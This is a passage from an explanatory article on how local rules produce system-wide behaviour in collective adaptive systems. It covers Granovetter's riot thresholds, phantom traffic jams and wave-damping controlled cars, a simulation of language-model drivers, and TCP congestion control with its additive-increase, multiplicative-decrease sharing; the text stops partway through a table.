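# How local interaction rules produce system-wide behaviour in collective adaptive systems, and what keeps such systems stable

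## What collective adaptive systems are, and how local rules can produce system-wide patterns

A collective adaptive system is a large set of different, autonomous entities that interact and adjust their behaviour with no central controller. Examples include road traffic, the Internet, financial markets, ant colonies and populations of AI programs that exchange messages. Entities that decide for themselves, such as drivers, computers, trading programs and AI models, are called agents. Agents follow local rules, which determine how they respond to what they can observe themselves. A driver brakes when the gap to the car in front shrinks, without seeing the rest of the motorway. Yet patterns that no driver planned, such as waves of stopped cars, form across the motorway. Researchers want to explain how the drivers' rules lead to these waves, and to work out when a small disturbance dies away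 and when it spreads.

Whether a system is a collective adaptive system depends more on who makes the decisions than on what its parts are. In a 4G phone network, the operator usually allocates the radio spectrum centrally, block by block. *Collective Adaptive Systems* (Hillston, Pitt and colleagues, 2015) describes an alternative in which each phone acquires and releases blocks itself. The phones and masts could be the same in both designs, but only the second is a collective adaptive system. A central controller also needs a plan or picture of the whole system, which no single phone has (De Wolf and Holvoet, 2005, *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation*).

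A large number of independent decisions does not qualify either. If ten thousand households turn up their electric heating on the same cold evening, demand peaks sharply, but the weather causes the peak, and each household would have done the same alone. If instead the price of electricity rises with demand and households respond to it, the households interact, because each one's choice changes the price the others face. Agents can interact without communicating, or even knowing of each other. *Programming the Interactions of Collective Adaptive Systems by Relying on Attribute-based Communication* (Abd Alrahman, De Nicola and Loreti, 2017) gives the example of an ant that lays a scent trail to find its way home. Other ants follow strong scent, so the ant redirects them by changing the ground they walk on.

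Researchers differ slightly on whether the agents have to cooperate. Wirsing, De Nicola and Jähnichen write of "collaborating entities" in *Rigorous Engineering of Collective Adaptive Systems*, whereas the University of Geneva's *Collective Adaptive Systems* page allows for agents that pursue individual goals. The wider usage is more useful, since traders in a market and drivers on a road mostly have no common aim and still produce patterns together.

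### Where the field came from

The term "collective adaptive systems" is European and fairly recent. Kernbach, Schmickl and Timmis (2011) wrote the position paper *Collective Adaptive Systems* for a workshop on the subject that the European Commission held in Brussels in November 2009. They grouped insect colonies, human crowds, cars on streets and computers on the Internet in one class, and asked whether artificial systems that keep developing on their own remain controllable in the long run.

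The EU then funded research in this area. The ASCENS project worked on what its members called ensembles, systems with massive numbers of nodes that have to adapt to new conditions without interrupting their service. A coordination project, FOCAS, organised joint meetings of the funded groups, according to its entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. In December 2014, researchers met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. Some worked on concurrent systems, in which many processes run at once and share resources, and others on systems that adapt to a changing environment. The seminar was meant to combine the two groups' methods so that designers could predict the behaviour of very large systems.

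ISoLA, a conference series on formal methods in software, ran its first track on the topic in the same year, titled "Rigorous Engineering of Autonomic Ensembles". Further editions followed roughly every two years. In ISoLA's *Tracks*, the organisers of the 2026 edition extend the scope to generative AI (models that produce text and other content) and agentic AI (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). They worry that the behaviour of such components is underspecified and hard to explain, and that at scale the uncertainty can spread from one component to the next.

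### Emergence

Much of the theory is older than the name of the field, and its central term, emergence, has long been used loosely. De Wolf and Holvoet proposed a working definition because they found people using the word as a synonym for self-organisation. They say a system exhibits emergence when interactions between its parts (the micro level) produce, over time, coherent patterns or properties of the whole (the macro level) that are novel with respect to those parts.

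De Wolf and Holvoet call the pattern "novel" because no part holds a representation of it and nobody could find it by examining one part in isolation. The parts still account for the pattern, but one has to study them together, in place, to see it. The pattern also influences the parts, as when ants create a trail that then steers them. Self-organisation is a separate property, which a system has when it acquires and keeps a structure without outside control, as when wireless devices build a network by detecting one another.

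De Wolf and Holvoet list robustness among the characteristics of emergence. A flock persists when some birds replace others, and damage to an emergent system lowers its performance gradually. This holds for many systems, but it can't be assumed, as an older example from sociology shows.

### One hundred people in a square

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied choices between two options where the appeal of one depends on how many others have already taken it, such as whether to join a strike, adopt birth control in a village or walk out of a boring lecture. His running example was a riot in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. A person with a threshold of 0 will start rioting alone.

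Suppose 100 people in a square each have a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99 with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot ends with one participant, because nobody else will join a lone rioter.

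Macy and Evtushenko (2020) show in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that, in general, everyone in a group of N people joins only if, for every L from 0 to N − 1, more than L people have a threshold of L or less. The altered crowd fails this condition at a single value of L.

| People already rioting (L) | Original crowd: people with threshold L or less | Altered crowd: people with threshold L or less |
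|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 (stops here) |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

The average threshold is 49.5 in the original crowd and 49.51 in the altered one, so someone who knew only the average would predict the same outcome for both. A group with a much lower average can even be less active. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group in which every member has a threshold of one, and nothing happens because nobody will go first. Inferring people's dispositions from the outcome is also unreliable. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing his first crowd as radicals and his second as solid citizens watching a demented troublemaker, although the crowds differ only by one step in one person's threshold.

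Small changes in thresholds can have large effects even when the thresholds aren't evenly spaced. Granovetter tried a bell curve of thresholds with the mean fixed at 25 and varied only the standard deviation. As the standard deviation rises towards about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. Just past that point, it jumps to nearly 100. He computed these results with r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at step t and F(x) is the share of people whose thresholds are at or below x. The process stops where F(r) = r, when the people willing to riot at the current level are exactly those already rioting.

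Real people don't follow their thresholds this exactly. Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups of 100 at Granovetter's critical spread, but let members sometimes act below their threshold or hold back above it, with an average error rate of 3%. Without errors, a quarter of the groups mobilised almost completely and the rest failed. With errors, all of them reached full participation within about 25 steps, because occasional members who joined below their threshold carried the cascade over gaps in the distribution. Individual randomness therefore made the group's behaviour more predictable. This effect was stronger in groups of 1,000 and weak in groups of ten, which stayed hard to predict. Errors could also set off a cascade in groups that would otherwise have reliably stayed quiet, making those groups less predictable.

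These results come from calculation and simulation, so they show what threshold rules can do but not how often real crowds are close to such an edge. (Researchers have since measured threshold rules in AI agents.) They also show that a collective outcome depends partly on the differences among the agents, which the literature calls heterogeneity, and not only on their average inclination.

### Stability, feedback and prediction

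A system is stable if, after a small disturbance, it returns to its earlier state or stays within stated bounds. For example, traffic is stable if it is flowing evenly again a minute after one driver taps the brakes. The outcome in Granovetter's original crowd is unstable in this sense, because a tiny change in membership reduces the number of rioters from 100 to one.

Whether a disturbance fades depends largely on feedback, the effect of agents' actions on what they next observe. Damping feedback counteracts a disturbance, as when shoppers even out checkout queues by joining the shortest one. Amplifying feedback adds to it, as in the riot, or in a bank run, where every withdrawal gives the remaining depositors another reason to withdraw. Damping can go wrong if it comes late or if everyone applies it at once. For example, drivers who all leave a jammed road for an empty one jam the second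 road, and then drive back. Hillston and colleagues call this repeated switching between adaptations "thrashing", and they name oscillating feedback as a hazard of cloud computing, where many automated programs compete for the same servers.

A tipping point is the value of some quantity beyond which the collective outcome changes abruptly. One example is the standard deviation of 12.2 in Granovetter's crowds, where people's thresholds for joining in follow a bell curve.

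Predicting such systems agent by agent soon becomes infeasible, because even a hundred agents with two options each have 2¹⁰⁰ possible configurations, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Mean-field theory avoids this by treating each agent as responding to average conditions instead of to particular neighbours. For example, an epidemic model can base each person's risk on the infected share of the whole population. The modeller then only has to track how many agents are in each state, a number with 101 possible values for the hundred agents above. This approximation is justified because a very large population of randomly changing agents tends towards deterministic average behaviour.

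Granovetter's equation is of this type, since everybody in it reacts to the overall share of rioters, and his follow-up calculations show where the method fails. Suppose a city's population has the evenly spaced thresholds, and crowds of 100 form from it at random. The equation predicts that everyone riots. But a crowd has a 37% chance of containing nobody with threshold 0, and a 14% chance of containing exactly one such person and nobody with threshold 1, so just over half of the crowds end with no rioters or one. The outcome also depends on who watches whom. Suppose a person has a threshold of 50%, 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, and friends count double. If that person has 20 friends there and 15 of them are rioting, the rioters' weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. When Granovetter's co-workers simulated friendships of this kind in the original crowd,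 the most common result for most settings was a single rioter.

### Conflict, stability over time, and membership

Three questions come up in the design of any collective adaptive system, and in the study of those that nobody designed.

Agents in these systems often compete for the same thing. Each phone in the decentralised 4G network, for example, gains by taking all the bandwidth it can get. According to the CORDIS description of QUANTICOL, another EU project, entities may compete for shared resources even while they work towards a common goal. Agents can settle these conflicts through a price, a queue, a convention or a body of rules. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Jeremy Pitt, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, presented work in which the agents agree on rules for sharing a pooled resource, and an outside measure then tests whether the rules spread power fairly among them.

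Reaching a good state is not much use if the system soon leaves it. Hillston and colleagues suggest measuring how fast a system settles after it starts to adapt, how often it adapts again, and how close it ends up to its goal. A system that settles quickly but adapts again too often is thrashing.

An open system is one whose membership changes while it runs, such as a file-sharing network that users enter and quit. Abd Alrahman and colleagues' claim that components may come and go without disturbing the overall behaviour, which they list among the defining features of collective adaptive systems, is better read as an engineering goal than as a fact about such systems. Granovetter called entry and departure one of the most obvious ways for a distribution of thresholds to change, and in his riot example, replacing one person was enough to stop the riot. Some engineered programs do meet the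 goal, above all self-stabilising ones, which settle on the correct result from any starting state. Because an open system has no fixed membership, Hillston and colleagues advise that it may be better to state goals as proportions of the agents than as absolute numbers.

### Two directions of design

A designer can write the local rules and then observe what the whole system does, or specify what the whole should do and derive the local rules from that. Casadei (2022), in *Macroprogramming*, illustrates the difference with a swarm of robots that should form a shape. Traditionally, the designer looks for a program for the individual robot that will result in the shape. In macroprogramming, the designer writes one program for the swarm, and an underlying layer of software turns it into instructions for each robot.

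Working upwards from the rules is natural for anyone imitating ants or birds, and it is the only way to study a system that already exists. Its key problem, according to Abbas, Shaheen and Amin (2015) in *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems*, is the unpredictability seen in Granovetter's example, because interactions may produce collective behaviour that nobody wanted. They favour a milder form of the downward approach, in which the designer also sets roles and norms that the agents use to coordinate. The full downward approach promises stronger guarantees. In *Resiliency with Aggregate Computing*, Viroli and Beal (2016) argue that these systems are difficult because designers must engineer the resilient behaviour of the collective and the details of each device at the same time, and their method puts the two in separate layers. Beal told the Dagstuhl seminar that proving properties of such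 systems with ordinary methods is effectively impossible, but that programs assembled from suitable building blocks can have the desired properties by construction.

The downward approach, though, requires one designer to supply the program that every member runs. This is realistic for a robot swarm or a sensor network, but not for motorists, rival trading firms or AI agents that belong to different owners. In those cases a designer can still change the conditions the agents respond to. Hillston and colleagues give the example of an electricity grid that charges less at quiet times of day. Customers still buy power as cheaply as they can, so load shifts to those times.

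## Stop-and-go waves in car traffic

Drivers mostly adjust their speed to the car directly in front. In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues showed that this is enough to produce a jam, even without an obstruction on the road.

### Jams without a bottleneck

Many jams start where something restricts the flow, such as roadworks or a busy slip road. Some traffic engineers hold that all jams start this way, and that a "phantom" jam is one whose cause hasn't been found. To rule out such causes, Sugiyama's group spaced 22 cars evenly around a flat, single-lane circle 230 m long and told the drivers to hold about 30 km/h while keeping a safe distance.

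Traffic on the circle flowed evenly at first. A jam emerged after roughly ten minutes, according to detailed data in *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009). *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, a news item in the mathematics magazine Plus, reports that some cars almost stopped while others sped up to 40 km/h to catch the car in front. The jam travelled backwards around the circle because cars kept leaving at its front while others joined at its back.

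In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (2013), Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues looked for the density at which jams form. They marked out a circle 314 m around, larger than Sugiyama's, in an indoor baseball stadium in Nagoya and varied the number of cars from 10 to 40. With 25 cars or fewer, traffic ran smoothly. With 28 to 34, speeds fluctuated widely, and at 28 to 30 cars both smooth and jammed flow occurred at the same density. They put the critical density at 80 to 90 cars per kilometre, a little below the 96 per kilometre on Sugiyama's circle. The critical density on Japanese expressways is only about 25 cars per kilometre, but cars there travel three times as fast and need about three times the spacing. The jams moved backwards at about 20 km/h on the circle, as they do on expressways.

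These estimates leave out most of the first day, when speed fluctuations didn't rise with density, even with 40 cars on the circle. Tadaki and colleagues attributed this to extremely cautious driving and based the rest of their analysis on the second day and the warm-up sessions. Dropping data after seeing the result somewhat weakens the estimate of the critical density. But the first day also suggests that a crowded road jams only if its drivers follow a certain kind of rule.

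### Why even flow breaks down

The optimal-velocity model, which Japanese physicists proposed in 1995, shows what kind of rule that is. It assumes that a driver has a preferred speed for every gap, V(gap), and corrects towards it:

acceleration = a × (V(gap) − speed)

V rises with the gap and levels off at the speed the driver would choose on an empty road. The driver's sensitivity, a, determines how quickly they correct their speed. If a is 1 per second, a driver going 1 m/s below V accelerates at 1 m/s².

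When all the gaps are equal and everyone drives at the speed V gives for that gap, nobody accelerates. Even flow is therefore possible at any density, but it is stable only if small disturbances die away as they pass from car to car.

Write k for the slope of V at the current gap, meaning how much faster the driver will go for each extra metre. Let the car in front stray from its place in the even flow by a small distance x, and let its follower stray by y. The follower's gap changes by x − y and its preferred speed by k(x − y), so the rule becomes

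y″ = a[k(x − y) − y′]

where y′ is the change in the follower's speed and y″ its acceleration. Suppose the car in front swings forwards and backwards regularly with angular frequency ω, which is 2π divided by the time one swing takes. The follower ends up swinging at the same frequency, and the ratio R of its swing to that of the car in front satisfies

R² = a²k² / [(ak − ω²)² + a²ω²]

The swing shrinks if R is below 1, that is, if the denominator is larger than a²k². Multiplying out the bracket, cancelling a²k² and dividing by ω² leaves

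ω² > a(2k − a)

If k is below a/2, the right-hand side is negative and every swing shrinks, so even flow is stable. If k is above a/2, slow swings break the inequality and grow. (On a closed circle only waves that fit a whole number of times can form, which raises the limit for 22 cars very slightly, to 0.51a.)

For example, suppose a = 1 per second, so the limit on the slope is 0.5, and the car in front gently speeds up and slows down once every 20 seconds.

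In light traffic, drivers might go 0.3 m/s faster for each extra metre of space ahead. R is then 0.80, so each car passes on 80% of the swing it receives, and less than 1% is left after 22 cars.

In dense traffic an extra metre matters more, and the slope might be 0.8, which makes R 1.04. Each driver exaggerates the swing by only 4%, which a passenger would hardly notice, but after 22 cars the swing is 2.4 times as large. Every swing that takes longer than about eight seconds also grows, by varying amounts. The calculation covers only small disturbances, so it explains why uniform flow breaks down but not what the finished jam looks like.

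Delay causes the amplification. A driver needs about 1/a seconds to reach the right speed, and by then the gap has changed. The steeper V is, the larger the speed error and the next correction. Market prices overshoot in a similar way when traders react late. The slope of V also explains the critical density. At large gaps V is nearly flat, because a driver with an open road ignores an extra metre. As cars get closer together the slope rises, and at some point it exceeds a/2. Cautious drivers like those on Tadaki's first day may have had a flatter V.

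Drivers can watch how fast the gap is closing as well as how large it is. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) uses traffic equations with an additional term for the difference in speed between a car and the one ahead. If a driver adds an acceleration of c times that difference, the same algebra gives a milder condition for stability, k < a/2 + c. In the dense example, any c above 0.3 per second would restore stability. Even with this term, the paper treats uniform flow in congested traffic as unstable unless some car steadies it.

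### One controlled car among twenty

If every car adds a little to a stop-and-go wave, one car that doesn't can make up for many that do. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, with 21 or 22 cars on a 260 m circular track. They told the drivers to drive as if in rush-hour traffic and to emphasise catching up whenever a gap opened, so that nobody would smooth the waves on purpose. A wave formed in each run, and after it had lasted at least 45 seconds, one car changed how it drove.

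The researchers tried three versions, all based on holding the average speed of the traffic instead of copying the car in front:

- In experiment A, software held a set speed, which an observer supplied, and slowed down only when the gap became too short.
- In experiment B, a trained human driver did much the same by watching the speedometer.
- In experiment C, software worked out the target itself from the car's own average speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap. It closed large gaps slightly faster and followed the car in front when the gap was small.

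| Change from the wave to the best controlled period | A: software, set speed | B: human, set speed | C: software, own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in speed (standard deviation) | −81% | −50% | −55% |
| Fuel per 100 km, all cars | −43% | −22% | −28% |
| Hard braking, per car and kilometre | −99% | −76% | −74% |
| Cars passing per hour | +14% | +10% | −2.5% |

Experiment A gives the strongest evidence about the cause, because Stern and colleagues changed the set speed several times while the same people kept driving. The wave shrank at 6.5 m/s and nearly vanished at 7.5 m/s. It returned at 8 m/s, which was faster than the traffic as a whole could go, died down again at 7.5 m/s, and reappeared once a person took back control of the speed. The size of the benefit is less certain, because there was one short run per method and the table compares the wave with the best controlled period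 of each run.

On a circular road, one car can be enough to damp a stop-and-go wave, because a swing that travels all the way round returns to the car where it started. In the worked example, with dense traffic and a slope of 0.8, 21 ordinary cars together enlarge a 20-second swing 2.3 times. If the 22nd car passes on less than about 43% of the swing it receives, the swing gets smaller with every lap.

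Automation alone doesn't damp stop-and-go waves. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead, is itself a following rule with a delay. Vanderbilt University's *Road test proves adaptive cruise control can add to traffic jam problem* (2019) reports that it did not cure phantom jams in an open-road test. In experiment B, a human driver with a target speed halved the variation without automation.

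### One hundred controlled cars on Interstate 24

A circular track has no lane changes, exits or drivers from outside the experiment, so the same research groups took the idea to Interstate 24 near Nashville, which carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day and has stop-and-go waves in most rush hours. The test ran from 14 to 18 November 2022, according to Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022). Drivers took 100 specially equipped cars into ordinary traffic, while 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of road tracked the vehicles around them. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES*, the project's own page, puts the controlled cars at about 5% of traffic, whereas Hayat and colleagues expected 1 to 3%, or one controlled car for every 30 to 100 others.

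Control had two layers, according to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*. A central program, the speed planner, sent target speeds to the cars over the phone network, and a controller in each car used the car's own sensors to follow them. The cars did not communicate with one another. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) reports that the planner relied partly on commercial traffic data that arrived about three minutes late and averaged all lanes over stretches of 500 to 800 m. A wave travels a kilometre backwards in three minutes, so the planner could locate it only roughly from these data, and the controllers in the cars had to do much of the smoothing.

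Hayat and colleagues published the most detailed result, for one of the 100 cars, a Toyota RAV4 in the third of four lanes on the morning of 16 November. Its controller computed three accelerations and always applied the lowest. The first ruled out a collision even if the car ahead braked as hard as it could, the second moved the car towards its target speed, and the third anticipated what the car ahead was doing. Without data from the planner, the controller set the target speed to the average speed of the car ahead over roughly one wave, plus a little extra to close large gaps.

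The variance of speed was 19.6 m²/s² in the 1,400 m ahead of the controlled car and 9.4 m²/s² in the 400 m behind it, a drop of 52%. The standard deviation fell by about 31%, from 4.4 to 3.1 m/s. In the nearest 200 m on each side, variance was 74% lower behind the car than ahead of it, but the oscillations came back about 600 m behind the car, and over 1,400 m on each side variance was 5% higher behind. This fits the theory, because on an open road the drivers behind the controlled car amplify whatever oscillation is left, and the wave never returns to the car to be damped again.

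It is also harder to tell what caused the difference on an open road, because nobody could rerun the same rush hour with the controller off. The cars ahead served as the comparison, but a wave can weaken as it travels for reasons unrelated to the controlled car. Hayat and colleagues therefore also checked the leftmost lane, which had no controlled car in that stretch, and found that the wave passed through the whole stretch. This is quite convincing evidence of a local effect in that run. However, the result comes from one car and one wave, and motorway lanes differ in who uses them, so the average benefit could be well above or below 52%.

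The evidence is weaker for the fleet as a whole. *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles*, a team member's summary, reports that traffic density fell by 8% overall and by 52% while congestion was forming at bottlenecks. But density also depends on how many people drive that morning, and the team tried many combinations of planner and controller, which left little road time for each. Fuel savings are also uncertain. On the circle, fuel loggers measured consumption in every car, but on a public road researchers have to infer other drivers' fuel use from their speeds. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a digest of a blog post by the Berkeley team, gives energy savings of 15 to 20% around the controlled cars. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that one controller, which the team trained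 by trial and error, saved over 15% in simulation when waves were large. These figures are compatible, but they don't fully support the project page's claim that the test showed lower fuel use for all vehicles in the traffic stream. Switching control on and off at random over many mornings would settle much of the uncertainty.

The method is also harder to apply in real traffic, which is an open system. A controlled car absorbs a wave by leaving a gap and letting it shrink, but on a multi-lane road other drivers can move into that gap. A close cut-in could switch the controller off, and the driver then had to restore the distance by hand. When the radar lost the car ahead, the controller could keep using the last, slow traffic speed it had measured. The controlled car then drove too slowly, the gap widened, and the car ahead stayed out of range. Hayat and colleagues dealt with this by having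 the software gradually increase the assumed gap while the signal was missing, so that the car sped up and closed the distance.

### Drivers run by a language model

Qi and Guan (2026), in *Sustained Heterogeneity*, simulated 22 cars on a 230 m ring, each driven by a large language model. Every half second, the model received the car's speed, its gap, how fast the gap was closing and the last five seconds of these values. It wrote out its reasoning and then chose a change of speed. Its instructions were to drive steadily at around 30 km/h and never to hit the car in front. A conventional safety program could overrule it to prevent a collision, and the models could not communicate with each other.

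Waves formed, and the jams moved backwards at about 19 km/h, close to the 20 km/h of jams among human drivers. The cars' average speed was 5.4 m/s, with a standard deviation of 2.12 m/s. When a standard car-following formula drove all 22 cars instead, they went at a steady 7.8 m/s. Qi and Guan then ran six controls to test whether a familiar mechanism could explain the waves.

| What drove the 22 cars | Standard deviation of speed (m/s) |
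|---|---|
| Language models, standard settings | 2.12 |
| 1. Formula with random jolts | 0.157 |
| 2. Formula with jolts that persist for about half a second | 0.366 |
| 3. Formula with different following distances for each car | below 0.001 |
| 4. Formula with a half-second delay | below 0.001 |
| 5. Optimal-velocity model | 0.035 at most |
| 6. Language models, randomness of output ("temperature") from 0.1 to 0.9 | 1.97 to 2.18 |

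Their explanation is that the models keep making different decisions in nearly identical situations. Ten seconds into one run, three neighbouring cars had gaps of 5.0 to 5.5 m and the same speed. Two of the models slowed their cars by 0.1 m/s, while the third model sped up its car by 0.5 m/s, even though that car had the smallest gap. In 18% of the decision rounds in that run, the models made opposite decisions for at least one pair of cars in similar conditions. These differences shrank the gaps until, after 5.4 seconds, one car had to brake hard and a wave started. The name "sustained heterogeneity" refers to the new differences that enter every half second and keep the disturbance from dying out.

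The controls support this less firmly than the table suggests. The fifth is hard to interpret because Qi and Guan treat high sensitivity as the unstable case, whereas in the standard model a larger a raises the limit a/2 and so makes even flow more stable. The third and fourth may have had too little random disturbance to test anything. According to the methods, every car received slight random jolts, which at the rate seen in the first control should have produced a deviation of about 0.035 m/s, but the reported values are below 0.001. If those runs had no jolts, the fourth is weak evidence, because identical cars that start perfectly evenly spaced stay that way even when even flow is unstable. The sixth is more useful because it shows that reducing the randomness doesn't remove the waves, although Qi and Guan's analysis finds that random variation between individual calls to the model starts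 them.

They also mixed the two kinds of driver to see how many language models it takes to upset the rest.

| Cars per km | Cars on the ring | Critical share of language-model drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 43.5 | 10 | none (no jam even at 100%) |
| 60.9 | 14 | 0.79 |
| 78.3 | 18 | 0.50 |
| 95.7 | 22 | 0.23 |

At the highest density, the tipping point for jams was five language-model drivers among 22 cars. Seven of ten runs stayed free-flowing with four such drivers and five of eleven with five, while every run jammed with six. A small share of drivers can therefore decide the outcome for everyone, as committed minorities do when they change a convention. In Stern's experiment, one car in 21 was enough to calm the ring.

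The language models consistently reasoned about safety, weighing gap, speed and closing rate, but waves still formed. Qi and Guan conclude that collective stability can't be left to the model's reasoning and "must be enforced at the dynamics layer", the rules that turn decisions into motion. Their results give good support to the claim that reasoning is not enough. Enforcing stability through the dynamics is a plausible remedy, and the controlled cars in the ring and motorway tests are examples of it, but the simulation did not test one. The full safety program reduced the variation in speed from 3.00 m/s with a minimal version to 2.11 m/s without stopping the waves. Qi and Guan suggest that a design in which the language model only adjusts the settings of a car-following formula would be less vulnerable, but they have not compared the two designs.

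The critical share of 0.23 depends on this set-up. All the language-model drivers ran on GLM-4-Flash, a small model far behind the strongest of 2026, with one Chinese-language prompt. The other cars kept a headway of 0.3 seconds and a minimum gap of 0.5 m, much closer than the usual two-second rule, and reacted so well that they passed on hardly any disturbance. Mixing language models with human drivers would be a different case, since Sugiyama's drivers jammed at 96 cars per kilometre with no language models on the road. Traffic was also more stable on a ring twice as long with the same density and share of language models. Qi and Guan want the critical share to inform deployment rules, but say that the numbers need checking on other models first.

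## How computers share Internet capacity without a central controller

Computers on the Internet send data in packets, small blocks that routers pass from link to link. When packets arrive at a link faster than it can carry them, the router puts them in a queue, and once the queue is full it discards new arrivals. One link may carry a video stream, a file backup and a phone call at the same time, from computers that have no contact with each other. Nobody assigns these computers shares of the link's capacity, so each one sets its own sending rate based only on which of its packets arrived and how long the round trip took.

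The Internet's designers left the sharing of capacity to the computers at the ends because they wanted to join many kinds of network and couldn't assume that all of them would handle requests for capacity. In ATM, a rival technology of the 1980s and 1990s, a computer had to make such a request before sending anything, according to Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*. Kelly (2003), in *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control*, points out that the Internet's design lets anyone invent a new application without changing the network, but makes the network depend on the computers at its edge to cooperate.

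### The congestion collapse of 1986

In October 1986 the connection between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, two sites 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. A message of 1,000 characters, which had taken a quarter of a second, now took more than three minutes. This was the first in a series of slowdowns that engineers called congestion collapses. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) reports what Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels found when they investigated.

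Most of the trouble came from the way computers replaced lost packets. Under TCP, the protocol that most Internet traffic used, the receiver acknowledges the data it gets. If no acknowledgement arrives in time, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends it again. The specification suggested waiting for twice the average round-trip time. That works on a quiet network, but as a link fills up, queues make round-trip times longer and much more variable. Jacobson calculated that they vary by a factor of sixteen at 75% of capacity, and that a timer set to twice the average can cope only with loads up to about 30%.

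Above that load, senders retransmitted packets that were merely waiting in a queue. The copies lengthened the queue, which delayed more acknowledgements and so made more timers expire. This is amplifying feedback, as in a bank run. The links stayed busy delivering duplicates. In one of Jacobson's recordings, a single connection used only 35% of its available capacity for new data and wasted the rest on repeats, sending some of the data five times.

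### Conservation of packets

Jacobson's remedy starts from a principle he called conservation of packets: a connection running steadily should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left. The amount of data in transit then stays constant, so queues can't keep growing.

A receiver can't acknowledge packets faster than the slowest link on the path delivers them, so a sender that releases one packet per acknowledgement sends at the speed of that link. It needs no information about where the link is or how fast it runs. The sender only has to set its window, the number of packets that can be in transit at once. With a window of ten packets and a round trip of a tenth of a second, it sends 100 packets per second.

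Jacobson looked for the ways in which a connection could violate the principle, and found three.

A new connection has no acknowledgements to set its pace. Older software sent a full window at once, and a computer on a fast local network could hit the next router with a burst at 200 times the speed of the link beyond it. Jacobson's "slow start" begins with a window of one packet and adds one packet for every acknowledgement. The window therefore doubles with each round trip and reaches 64 packets after six, but the sender never exceeds twice the rate the path can carry. In a repeat of the recording above, the connection with slow start had no retransmissions.

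A running connection breaks the principle when its retransmission timer expires too early. Jacobson made the software track both the average round-trip time and the typical deviation from it, and set the timer to the average plus twice that deviation. If the same packet needs several retransmissions, the sender waits exponentially longer before each one.

Finally, the path may not have room for the window, for example because other connections have started. Jacobson used packet loss to detect this. On most networks, far fewer than 1% of packets were damaged in transit, so a missing packet almost always meant that a queue had overflowed. Existing routers already dropped packets when their queues overflowed, so nobody had to modify them. The sender halves its window after a loss and otherwise increases it by about one packet per round trip.

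Jacobson tested the whole package with four pairs of computers that shared one link, under conditions chosen to cause congestion. Without the congestion rule, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were retransmissions, one connection got less than a tenth of an equal share, and about a quarter of the link's capacity was wasted. With the rule, 89 of 8,281 packets were retransmissions and the link ran at full capacity.

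A test with one run of each version can't show what the rule does on a network of millions, so the history of the Internet is better evidence. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, predicted in 1995 that growing web traffic would make the Internet collapse, but it didn't. Systems Approach acknowledges that nobody can rerun history without congestion control, but the events of 1986 had shown what failure would look like. It also says the repair was quick because only a few operating systems needed the change and a small community maintained them, neither of which is true today.

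### Why adding and halving leads to equal shares

Halving the sending rate after a loss and otherwise increasing it by a constant amount is called additive increase and multiplicative decrease. Many rules would prevent collapse, because senders only need to slow down when the network is overloaded. Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, showed why this one also divides the capacity evenly.

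In their model, several senders share one link, which sends them all the same one-bit signal at the same moment, indicating whether it is overloaded. No sender has information about the link's capacity, the number of other senders or their rates. Each changes its rate x to a + bx, with one pair of constants a and b for increases and another for decreases.

Suppose sender A starts at 80 and sender B at 10 on a link with a capacity of 100. Both increase their rates by the same amount until the link is full, and then both halve their rates.

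| Moment | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| Link full | 85 | 15 | 70 |
| After first halving | 42.5 | 7.5 | 35 |
| Link full | 67.5 | 32.5 | 35 |
| After second halving | 33.75 | 16.25 | 17.5 |
| Link full | 58.75 | 41.25 | 17.5 |
| After third halving | 29.4 | 20.6 | 8.75 |
| Link full | 54.4 | 45.6 | 8.75 |

Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the gap between them unchanged, while halving both rates halves the gap, because the faster sender loses more. After ten halvings the gap is below 0.1, and both rates rise and fall together between 25 and 50, although neither sender detects the other.

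Other combinations of increase and decrease don't have this effect. The next table shows the rates of A and B each time the link fills up, from the same starting point. "Multiply" as an increase means that both rates grow by the same percentage, and "subtract" means that both senders cut their rates by 5.

| Increase | Decrease | First time full | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
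| Add | Halve | 85 / 15 | 67.5 / 32.5 | 58.8 / 41.3 | 54.4 / 45.6 |
| Add | Subtract | 85 / 15 | 85 / 15 | 85 / 15 | 85 / 15 |
| Multiply | Halve | 88.9 / 11.1 | 88.9 / 11.1 | 88.9 / 11.1 | 88.9 / 11.1 |
| Multiply | Subtract | 88.9 / 11.1 | 93.2 / 6.8 | 98.0 / 2.0 | 100 / 0 |

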